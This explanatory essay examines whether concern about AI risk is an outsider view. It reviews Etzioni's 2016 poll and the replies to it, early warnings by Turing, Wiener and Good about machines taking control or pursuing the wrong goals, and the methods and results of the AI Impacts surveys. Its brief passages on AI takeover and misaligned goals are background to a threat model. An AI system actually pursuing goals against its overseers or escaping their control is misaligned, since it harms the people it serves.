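# Surveys of machine learning researchers and the claim that AI risk concern is an outsider view

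## What does it mean to call AI risk concern an outsider view?

"AI risk" usually means the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than today's will cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to and including extinction. The idea reached a wide public in the mid-2010s. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and around the same time the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were worried. Critics soon pointed out that none of the four was an AI researcher and said that the experts did not share their worry.

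The *outsider claim* is that people who do not build or study AI systems are concerned about AI risk, and that people who do build or study them are not. Whether the claim is true does not depend on whether the danger is real. It still matters, because legislators, journalists and most voters cannot check the technical arguments and have to rely on other people's judgment. Opinions are also easier to measure than the danger itself. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed published AI researchers, and the median respondent in the 2023 round gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. How strongly that figure counts against the outsider claim depends on which version of the claim is meant, since its proponents have meant several different things by it.

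### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published the clearest version of this claim in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016. His article was titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and its subtitle said that among the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". Etzioni was criticizing Bostrom, who had used surveys of AI researchers as his data on when human-level machines might arrive, and he responded with a survey of his own.

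AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows. The society elects Fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually sustained over ten years or more. The Fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty (41 percent) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", 6 (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never.

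The headline does not follow from those numbers alone, so Etzioni added a premise. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who put superintelligence further away than that do not regard it as a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, disputed the premise in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that Etzioni had asked about a date, not a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger. By their account, more than half of those who answered Bostrom saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

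Russell also objected that he had himself ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's questionnaire. Bostrom would have had to do much the same, since he had written that the typical expert forecast gave too little weight to late arrival dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, then, two of the best-known people warning about AI saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell added that the same data would have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also asked whether anyone would ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change because most of them lie more than 25 years away.

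Dafoe was not a neutral party, since he was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, as FHI mentioned when it announced the reply. But he and Russell were right on the main point, as the poll's own figures show. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably had no fear of superintelligence. The poll did not measure fear among the other 60. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2900 and looked forward to it. The share of respondents who were worried could therefore lie anywhere between zero and 75 percent.

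In a response dated 2 November 2016 and published underneath, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk. He responded to the objection that he had collected data on a different question only by writing that the two sides differed on many details and that time would tell.

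### Overpopulation on Mars, and a list of names

Andrew Ng had already defended the premise that Etzioni assumed. Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 he told the news site Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Fusion's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence* does include the outsider claim, describing Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", but those words are the reporter's. Ng was talking about timing, and about how little a researcher in 2015 could usefully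 do.

Ng repeated the comparison in a shorter form at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, as reported by Fortune (2016): "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In the same talk he acknowledged that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and said he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. His position had hardened somewhat years later, when he contrasted AI's many benefits with "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

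Other writers in 2015 went further than Ng. A *Popular Science* article titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better" said that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, "now or in the future". Ramez Naam, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates had not worked substantially with AI, then quoted researchers who were unconcerned. The blogger Scott Alexander collected and answered these pieces in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015. He wrote that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk, and that once famous scientists and investors did, they asked for real experts in the field instead.

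Alexander replied with a list of ten living researchers and two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He admitted only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers and respected industry scientists with good track records, and he required several strong public statements from each. The list included Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; David McAllester, who had called the prospect of self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous"; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial, error and reward). Sutton had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

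The list is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Alexander accepted statements about either extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", meaning a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Some people on the list expected a singularity without much minding it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. A hand-picked list, even of distinguished people, also cannot show how common a view is. Alexander accused Naam of cherry-picking, but his own list was a selection too, as he more or less acknowledged by calling it a "counter-list".

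Alexander's better argument concerned the skeptics. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory and appeared in most of the dismissive articles, had also said that an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off but that "we still need to think about it". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, also regularly cited on the skeptical side, thought the stakes high enough to justify work even on improbable scenarios. Alexander concluded that the two camps mostly agreed on the dates and differed over when to start preparing. That reading is generous to both sides, and it fits LeCun and Horvitz better than Ng, who saw no productive work to do. It does explain how journalists can cite the same researcher for either camp by quoting different sentences.

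The complaint has since changed again. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, publicly voiced concern, and staff at leading AI companies have also issued warnings. It is hard to call these people ignorant of the technology. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes the backlash that followed, in which critics asked how anyone could trust people whose livelihoods depend on AI, or on protection from AI, not to exaggerate. This charge differs from the outsider claim because it presupposes that insiders do voice the concern. Alexander had met an early form of it in the comments under his post. He answered that anyone who dismisses worried researchers as biased and worried non-researchers as ignorant has ruled out trusting anybody. A commenter objected that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons, which is logically correct. But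 anyone who takes that position has given up on settling the question by counting experts, so they can't cite the unworried ones either.

### Four versions of the claim

The statements so far do not all make the same claim. It helps to split them into four versions, because a finding that destroys one may leave another untouched:

1. The *no-one version*: no working AI researcher is concerned about catastrophic risk.
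2. The *fringe version*: some researchers are concerned, but they are a small and untypical minority.
3. The *knowledge version*: concern falls as knowledge of the technology rises.
4. The *origin version*: the idea that AI might be catastrophic came into the field from outside it.

The strongest version of the claim is that no AI researchers are worried about AI risk, and *Popular Science* printed something very close to it. One clear counterexample is enough to refute it, and Scott Alexander's 2015 list of concerned researchers contained several. Hardly anyone would defend this version if questioned, but people still speak loosely as if it were true ("AI researchers aren't worried about that").

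Etzioni's subtitle, with its "few believe", makes the fringe version of the claim. Refuting it takes a representative sample of the field in which a sizeable share of people are concerned. There is no agreed size below which a group counts as a fringe, though one researcher in fifty surely would and one in three surely would not. It is also unclear what counts as concern. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may consider herself an optimist, while a colleague may be appalled by the same number. Surveys can report how many people gave at least 5 or 10 percent, but readers have to decide whether that is worry. A large worried minority can also coexist with a large dismissive one. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* is a rebuttal, but even its title acknowledges that the dismissive group is big, and the article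 expresses surprise that AI researchers themselves now claim superintelligence is impossible.

The knowledge version, which appears in Fusion's aside about Musk and Hawking, is that people worry less about AI the more they know about it. If 70 percent of the public and 40 percent of AI researchers were worried, the fringe version would be false, since 40 percent is no fringe, but the knowledge version would still have some support. Evidence against it would be that researchers worry at least as much as the public does, or that leading and experienced researchers worry at least as much as their juniors. The word "knowledge" is ambiguous, though, because someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing the arguments about what a very capable system might do. Alexander complained that he saw little evidence that most AI researchers with opinions on the matter had followed the technical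 work on risk. If concern fell with the first kind of knowledge and rose with the second, each side would claim that the better-informed people agreed with it.

Surveys cannot test the origin version of the claim, because it is about history. Some people who worked on thinking machines warned of the risk on technical grounds well before the public debate began, which counts against this version.

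### Early warnings from inside the field

Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he wrote, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of Turing's views on intelligent machines, gives the context of this famous sentence. Turing had just been teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and he ended the sentence with a nod to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, so the tone is at least partly mischievous. He was plainer in another 1951 passage, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, where he wrote that the "new danger" of machines more intelligent than people "can give us anxiety". But just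 before that, he describes humiliation, which the species would feel even if it could still switch the machines off.

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His lecture *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* published in May 1960, started from checkers programs. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics its author had not foreseen. Wiener drew two general conclusions. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it is too late to step in, and it pursues the goal it has, whether or not that goal captures what its owner wanted. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles. A machine that learns from war games with badly chosen rules for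 victory may win on points at the cost of national survival. People who use machines that they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Dafoe and Russell, in their reply to Etzioni, credited Wiener with having stated the problem clearly and added that it was still unsolved.

Wiener's paper also reverses the knowledge version of the claim. He accused the general public of having "pooh-poohed" the dangers, and he thought they did so because they did not fully understand how modern machines work. They believed that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, which the checkers program had shown to be false.

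The statistician Irving John Good described the other half of the modern argument, the feedback loop. He wrote in 1959 that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow, and it may lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is based on a lecture he gave in December 1958 at IBM's research laboratory. Most of it is technical discussion of the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network and an ancestor of today's systems. Good raised the possibility of extermination as a specialist talking to other specialists about how to build such machines.

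Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," so he was not simply an alarmist. In an often-cited passage, he wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He then remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction.

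That remark gives some support to the origin version. So does the fact that Butler, a novelist whom both Turing and Wiener mention, imagined machines supplanting humanity in the 19th century, before the field of AI existed. The bare idea of a machine takeover did come from literature, and a philosopher, Bostrom, made it famous again in the 2010s. But the strong form of the origin version is false. The two main arguments behind the modern concern, about goals that do not match what people want and about machines that improve themselves, appear in the work of Wiener and Good decades before Bostrom, and both men presented them to technical audiences. Early warnings of this sort were still rare, and a handful of texts from 1951 to 1965 cannot show what the writers' colleagues thought. This history also doesn't show whether the warnings were correct.

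### Terms for reading the surveys

The fringe version is a claim about what share of researchers are concerned about AI risk, and the knowledge version is a claim about how concern changes with knowledge of the field. Testing either one requires surveys, and arguments about surveys rely on five terms.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The *mean* is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 84 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 20 percent. If the last person had said 14 percent instead of 84, the median would still be 5 percent, but the mean would be 6 percent. A few very worried people can therefore pull the mean far above the median, and a headline writer can choose which to report. Neither figure shows how many people are worried. The share of answers at or above some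 threshold does, and in this example two out of five researchers said 10 percent or more.

The *response rate* is the share of people successfully contacted who answered. Etzioni's poll reached 193 Fellows and 80 replied, a response rate of 41 percent.

*Non-response bias* is the distortion that arises when people who do not answer a survey hold different views from those who do. If 40 of 100 researchers are worried, and 60 percent of the worried ones reply but only 30 percent of the others do, the survey collects 24 worried answers and 18 unworried ones, which suggests that 57 percent of the field is worried. If 40 percent of each group reply, the survey collects 16 worried answers and 24 unworried ones, which gives the correct figure of 40 percent. The overall response rates are nearly the same (42 and 40 percent), so a low rate leaves room for bias but does not prove that there is any.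 The bias can run in either direction.

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. Suppose a pollster splits a large sample at random. She asks one half for the chance that advanced AI will end badly, and the median answer is 10 percent. She asks the other half for the chance that it will *not* end badly, and the median answer is 95 percent, which implies a 5 percent chance of a bad ending. Because the halves differ only by chance, the gap must come mostly from the wording. Format can have the same effect. Etzioni's survey gave Fellows four options, and the last one with a date covered everything from 25 years onward. Someone with only a vague sense that superintelligence was a long way off had to choose that option or "never".

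## What did the AI Impacts surveys ask, and what did researchers answer?

AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers, in several wordings, about the outcome of advanced AI, whereas Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows a single question about a date. The AI Impacts series, led by the researcher Katja Grace, is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and changed little from one wave to the next, so the 2023 survey, the largest, gives a fair picture of the others.

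### Who received the questions

AI Impacts staff list everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, look up each author's email address and write to them individually, rather than posting a link that people can pass around. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes this as more transparent than relying on somebody's judgment of who counts as an expert.

The surveys recruited mainly from conferences, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). For 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts added ICLR, a third top machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences that cover a wider range of AI and rank slightly lower; and JMLR, the field's top journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*,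 the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues and the two old ones held similar opinions, which suggests that the added venues did not spoil the comparison with earlier waves.

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how AI Impacts recruited respondents. The staff found working or once-working email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92 percent of the list, and put them in random order. They offered payment to the first 1,003 people and none to the next 1,003, compared the reply rates over a few days in October, and decided to pay everyone. Respondents could take the $50 reward as a gift card or prepaid card, or give it to charity. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The main batch went out on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October.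 Of the 20,066 messages, 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question, and 95 percent of those reached the last page.

The earlier waves were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts collected the fourth wave in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 authors and received 2,052 replies. It then removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. AI Impacts describes no such step in its account of the 2023 procedure, so small differences between the 2023 and 2024 results could partly come from cleaning the data differently.

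### One questionnaire, many paths

AI Impacts wants to ask far more questions than anyone will answer in 15 minutes, so it shows most of them to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. For several topics, it also randomly assigns each person one of two or three wordings of the same question, which lets the team measure framing effects directly.

Because questions went to random subsets of respondents, a given question can have far fewer answers than the survey had participants. Grace reports that this has misled readers, who see about 650 answers to a question in a survey of 2,778 people and conclude that three quarters of the respondents skipped it, when those people were never shown it. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a regular question answered it, and even the most skipped question was answered by 90 percent. A random subset gives an unbiased but less precise measure of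 the full group's opinions, with a margin of error that depends on the subset's size.

The staff tested questions on volunteers, who said aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. The staff also kept the wording almost identical across waves, so a change in the answers is unlikely to come from a change in the question, but a flaw in a 2016 question is likely to be in the 2024 version too.

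### Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes

AI Impacts asks nearly every respondent about extinction twice, in two differently structured questions. Early in the survey, it asks people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. It defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. This is a high bar, because "every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery as well as writing software, and the machines must do it all without human help.

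In what I will call the *five-outcome question*, respondents then divide 100 percent among five descriptions of the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity: extremely good (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing"), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, "human extinction").

Asking respondents to suppose that HLMI exists avoids the problem that Dafoe and Russell found in Etzioni's poll. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2150 has to answer as if it had arrived, so expecting it late can't be mistaken for being unconcerned about it. The answers are also not forecasts, because respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist have to set that doubt aside. The question's weakness is that it gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so each respondent decides what else belongs in the worst category.

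In 2023, 2,704 people, 97 percent of those who took part, answered the five-outcome question. On average they gave a 23 percent chance to an extremely good outcome (median 10), 29 percent to on balance good (25), 21 percent to neutral (20), 18 percent to on balance bad (15) and 9 percent to extremely bad (5). The medians add up to only 75 percent because each is calculated separately, so a mixture of outcomes attributed to "the median researcher" doesn't describe any particular person's answer.

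Of all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. Most of these researchers were unsure and gave some probability to both extremes. Grace and colleagues report that 68 percent of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48 percent of these net optimists still gave at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore net optimists who gave the worst category at least 5 percent, and they made up more than half of everyone who gave it that much. Among net pessimists, 59 percent gave at least 5 percent to an extremely good outcome.

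### Asking for the probability of extinction or disempowerment

At the end of the survey AI Impacts asks for a single number. Respondents state the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the question came in three variants:

- The *any-cause variant* names "future AI advances" as the cause. A random half of the respondents saw it, and 1,321 answered.
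- The *loss-of-control variant* names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A random quarter saw it, and 661 answered.
- The *100-year variant* repeats the any-cause wording and adds "within the next 100 years". The last quarter saw it, and 655 answered. It was new in 2023.

None of the three variants asks people to suppose that HLMI exists, so respondents who think AI will stall should give lower answers. Across the three variants, 2,637 people answered, or 95 percent of the wave.

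The table gives the results for the worst outcomes in all four waves. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. Two cells are based on a median of 10 percent, which means that at least half of the answers were 10 percent or higher.

| Wave | Question | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Five-outcome question, extremely bad | 5% | – | – | (352 in the wave) |
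| 2022 | Five-outcome question, extremely bad | 5% | – | – | (738 in the wave) |
| 2022 | Any-cause variant | 5% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control variant | 10% | – | at least half | 162 |
| 2023 | Five-outcome question, extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| 2023 | Any-cause variant | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control variant | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| 2023 | 100-year variant | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |
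| 2024 | Any-cause variant | 10% | 18.3% | at least half | – |
| 2024 | All variants together | 10% | 18.2% | 51% | 1,489 |

### Why the median is 5 percent and the mean 16

The mean answer to the 2023 any-cause variant was more than three times the median. The psychologist Julian Kauk reanalysed the 1,321 answers to compare them with those AI language models give to the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 23 percentage points.

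A hypothetical group of twenty researchers could reproduce all of this. Suppose four answer 0 percent, two answer 1, one answers 2, four answer 5, and the remaining nine answer 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80.

- The tenth and eleventh answers in order of size are both 5, so the median is 5 percent.
- The answers add up to 324, and 324 divided by 20 gives a mean of 16.2 percent.
- Nine of the twenty, or 45 percent, answered 10 percent or more (the real share was 47 percent).
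- Without the lowest and the highest answer, the range runs from 0 to 70 percent.
- The standard deviation is 23 points.

The three most worried people in this group contribute 200 of the 324 points, which is why the mean is so far above the median. Four of the twenty gave the median answer of 5 percent, while seven gave lower answers and nine gave higher ones.

The only guess in the example is the number of zeros. Kauk's range shows that at least one in twenty real respondents answered 0 percent, and the true share could be one in ten or one in five without changing the other figures much.

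The 2024 answers were similarly spread out. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania reads a chart from that wave as showing that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, half gave 10 percent or less, and a quarter gave more than 25 percent. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything". Researchers do disagree that widely about the size of the risk, and anybody who quotes one number as their view is misrepresenting them. But the same answers count against the fringe version of the outsider claim, because the quarter who put the chance of permanent catastrophe above 25 percent are hard to describe as a fringe of the people who replied. About as many all but ruled it out.

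### Answers that do not fit together

Some of the results in the table cannot all reflect carefully worked-out beliefs. The loss-of-control variant covers only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, while the any-cause variant covers all of them, so the loss-of-control outcome cannot be more probable. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a median of 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for any cause.

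Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two variants, even though different people answered them. If the answers in both groups have the standard deviation of 23 points that Kauk measured, the typical chance difference between the two means is 23 × √(1/1,321 + 1/661), or about 1.1 points. The actual difference is nearly three times that, at 3.2 points. A more likely explanation is that the loss-of-control wording mentions a specific way for AI to ruin humanity. Someone who has to think of a way unaided may come up with little and answer 1 percent, but the same person may give a higher number when the question mentions one. The survey doesn't show which number is closer to what people would say after longer thought.

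The answers to the 100-year variant are more consistent. A catastrophe within a century is also a catastrophe at any time, and the mean for the 100-year question is lower, as it should be (14.4 percent, against 16.2 percent for any time). The small difference suggests that respondents who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a hundred years. With groups of this size, though, a gap of 1.8 points is not much larger than chance could produce.

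The answers to the five-outcome question and the any-cause variant are also hard to reconcile, and here the same people answered both. The five-outcome question is conditional on HLMI existing, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. The five-outcome question should therefore produce a higher figure, but its mean is 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the any-cause variant. Some respondents could consistently answer this way if they fear AI systems well short of HLMI, such as ones that help someone build a plague. Others may have counted a permanent loss of human power as "on balance bad", a category that received 18 percent on average. These cases seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. More probably, people give a smaller number when they must also assign probabilities to four other outcomes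 than when they are asked only about extinction.

Grace concludes that respondents as a group should put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 5 percent or more, because some gave at least 5 percent for a catastrophe within a century and others gave at least 5 percent for one through loss of control. This logic is sound for people with consistent beliefs. If applied strictly, though, it would also mean that the 10 percent median for loss of control implies at least 10 percent for any cause, and the people asked about any cause gave a median of 5 percent. The 5 percent minimum holds because every version of the question had a median of at least 5 percent, not because the inference is reliable. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more varied widely with the question, from 38 to 51 percent, but was never small.

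### What respondents may have meant by catastrophe

AI Impacts included "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the direct question because Grace and her colleagues also cared about futures that amount to the end of humanity even though people are still alive, such as one in which machines run everything and humans can never again decide their own affairs. The surveys never separated the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment, so a respondent who answered 10 percent may have put extinction at 9 percent or at half a percent.

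Grace suspects that literal extinction makes up the smaller part. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in open-ended answers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She lists this among the surveys' limitations and warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. People may also picture different causes for the two outcomes, such as a sudden attack for one and a gradual handover of decisions for the other.

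Another part of the survey supports her suspicion. AI Impacts also asks a random half of respondents how much concern each of 11 AI scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. In 2023 the top worry was the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, which 86 percent of the 1,345 people asked considered a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the figure was 83 percent for false information, 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 percent for AI that causes a catastrophe. Researchers thus put the catastrophic scenarios well below the familiar ones, but more than two in five still thought they deserved substantial concern. That is close to the share who gave 10 percent or more in the direct question. The agreement carries some weight because the concern ratings require no probabilities, and a respondent who is careless with small percentages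 can still tell a serious worry from a trivial one.

### Did researchers become more worried in 2024?

The median answer to the five-outcome question was 5 percent in every wave from 2016 to 2023, even though the survey expanded from two venues to six and AI changed greatly, with ChatGPT released between the second and third waves. The median answer to the any-cause question then doubled within fourteen months, from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024.

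It would still be misleading, because people answer such questions in round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent, and seldom say 7. In 2023, 47 percent of those who answered the any-cause variant said 10 percent or more. The median answer was therefore 5, but the answer only three percentiles higher was 10. A small shift was enough to move the median from 5 to 10, and no shift could have produced a median of 6 unless many people changed how they pick numbers.

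The other statistics moved only slightly. The mean of the any-cause variant rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. With the three 2023 variants combined and weighted by number of answers, about 47 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent, and the mean was about 16.6 percent. In 2024 these figures were 51 percent and 18.2 percent, and 26 percent of the answers were 25 percent or higher. Researchers who answered in 2024 were probably somewhat more worried than those who answered in 2023. The rise is bigger than chance alone would usually produce, but the two groups consist of different people, and the team's removal of wrongly invited respondents in 2024 makes a rise of this size hard to interpret.

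### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim from these surveys is that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim, based on the 2022 wave, spread in 2023. That year Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traced it to the loss-of-control variant, which only 162 of the wave's 738 respondents had answered. Their median answer was 10 percent, so the "half of AI researchers" may have been as few as 81 people.

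Mitchell was right that the public had no idea how few answers the sentence rested on, and anyone who quoted it with the size of the whole wave overstated that number more than fourfold. The small number is a weaker objection to the figure itself, because AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its respondents. For a share near one half, the margin of error from random selection is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of answers, or about 8 percentage points for 162 people. If every respondent in the 2022 wave had answered the variant, the share answering 10 percent or more would very likely have been above 40 percent.

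The 2023 wave put the same variant to a new and larger group, and 661 people answered. The median was again 10 percent, and 51 percent gave 10 percent or more, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The number Mitchell had doubted held up with four times as many answers and three times as many venues.

The sentence still misreports the finding. It mentions only extinction, but respondents were judging extinction or disempowerment together, and Grace thinks extinction may be the smaller part. It also relies on the question variant that drew the highest numbers. In the same 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 41 percent on the 100-year variant and 38 percent on the five-outcome question. Listeners may also take "half see a 10 percent chance" to mean that half the field agrees on a figure. That half gave anything from 10 to 100 percent, and the other half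 gave less than 10, in many cases 0 or 1.

Newer versions of the sentence are more accurate. In its report on the 2024 wave, Portfolio wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10 percent or more. This version includes disempowerment, presents 10 percent as a minimum, and is based on all the variants together, with 1,489 answers instead of 162. The words "AI researchers" are still inaccurate, because the respondents had all published at one of six venues in 2023, and about nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply.

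## Could the results come from who chose to reply?

Only 17 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey replied in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. If those who didn't reply worry much less about AI than those who did, the 5 percent median describes only the respondents, and the claim that AI risk concern is an outsider view could still be true of the field.

In January 2024, a commenter who signs as lilly questioned the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) under Grace's summary of it on the effective altruism movement's forum. Members of that movement try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and often rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. lilly admitted to wanting to believe the results, but argued that researchers unconcerned about AI are less likely to open a survey about its future and would have answered it differently.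 Leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 percent (*JAMA*) or 65 percent (*BMJ*) for this reason. lilly also mentioned a computer science professor, sympathetic to worries about AI, who said the results did not match what colleagues in the field say.

The suspicion is stronger because Grace's group is known for its interest in AI risk, and two funders with the same interest, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the 2023 wave. Researchers who worry about AI risk therefore have more reason to reply than those who think the worry is nonsense.

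At least one person refused because of the survey's content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American in January 2024 (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had read the questions and declined because many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The other critics in the article did not refuse for that reason. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, so the results include the answers of someone who calls the extinction questions baseless speculation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who traced the 2022 figure), ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her, although she suspected that junior people and people "keen to have their voices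 heard" were more likely to reply. Dietterich's case shows that opinion can keep people out of the survey, but not how often that happens.

Margaret Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Even if everyone invited had replied, the results would apply only to authors at the six venues AI Impacts chose.

### What people knew when they decided

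AI Impacts' main defense is that its invitation was vague and didn't mention risk. Researchers who don't know that a survey is about catastrophe can't decline because of it. The answers look very different when people do choose by topic. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people who had come to a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, their median answer to a similar question fell between 40 and 60 percent.

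The invitation did give recipients some clues about the survey, though. It linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers and their affiliations. The linked pages say little about extinction, but Grace and colleagues concede that recipients were increasingly likely to recognize the survey because the press had widely covered earlier waves. In the 2024 wave, only four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written comments, but most people who recognized her would have had no reason to say so.

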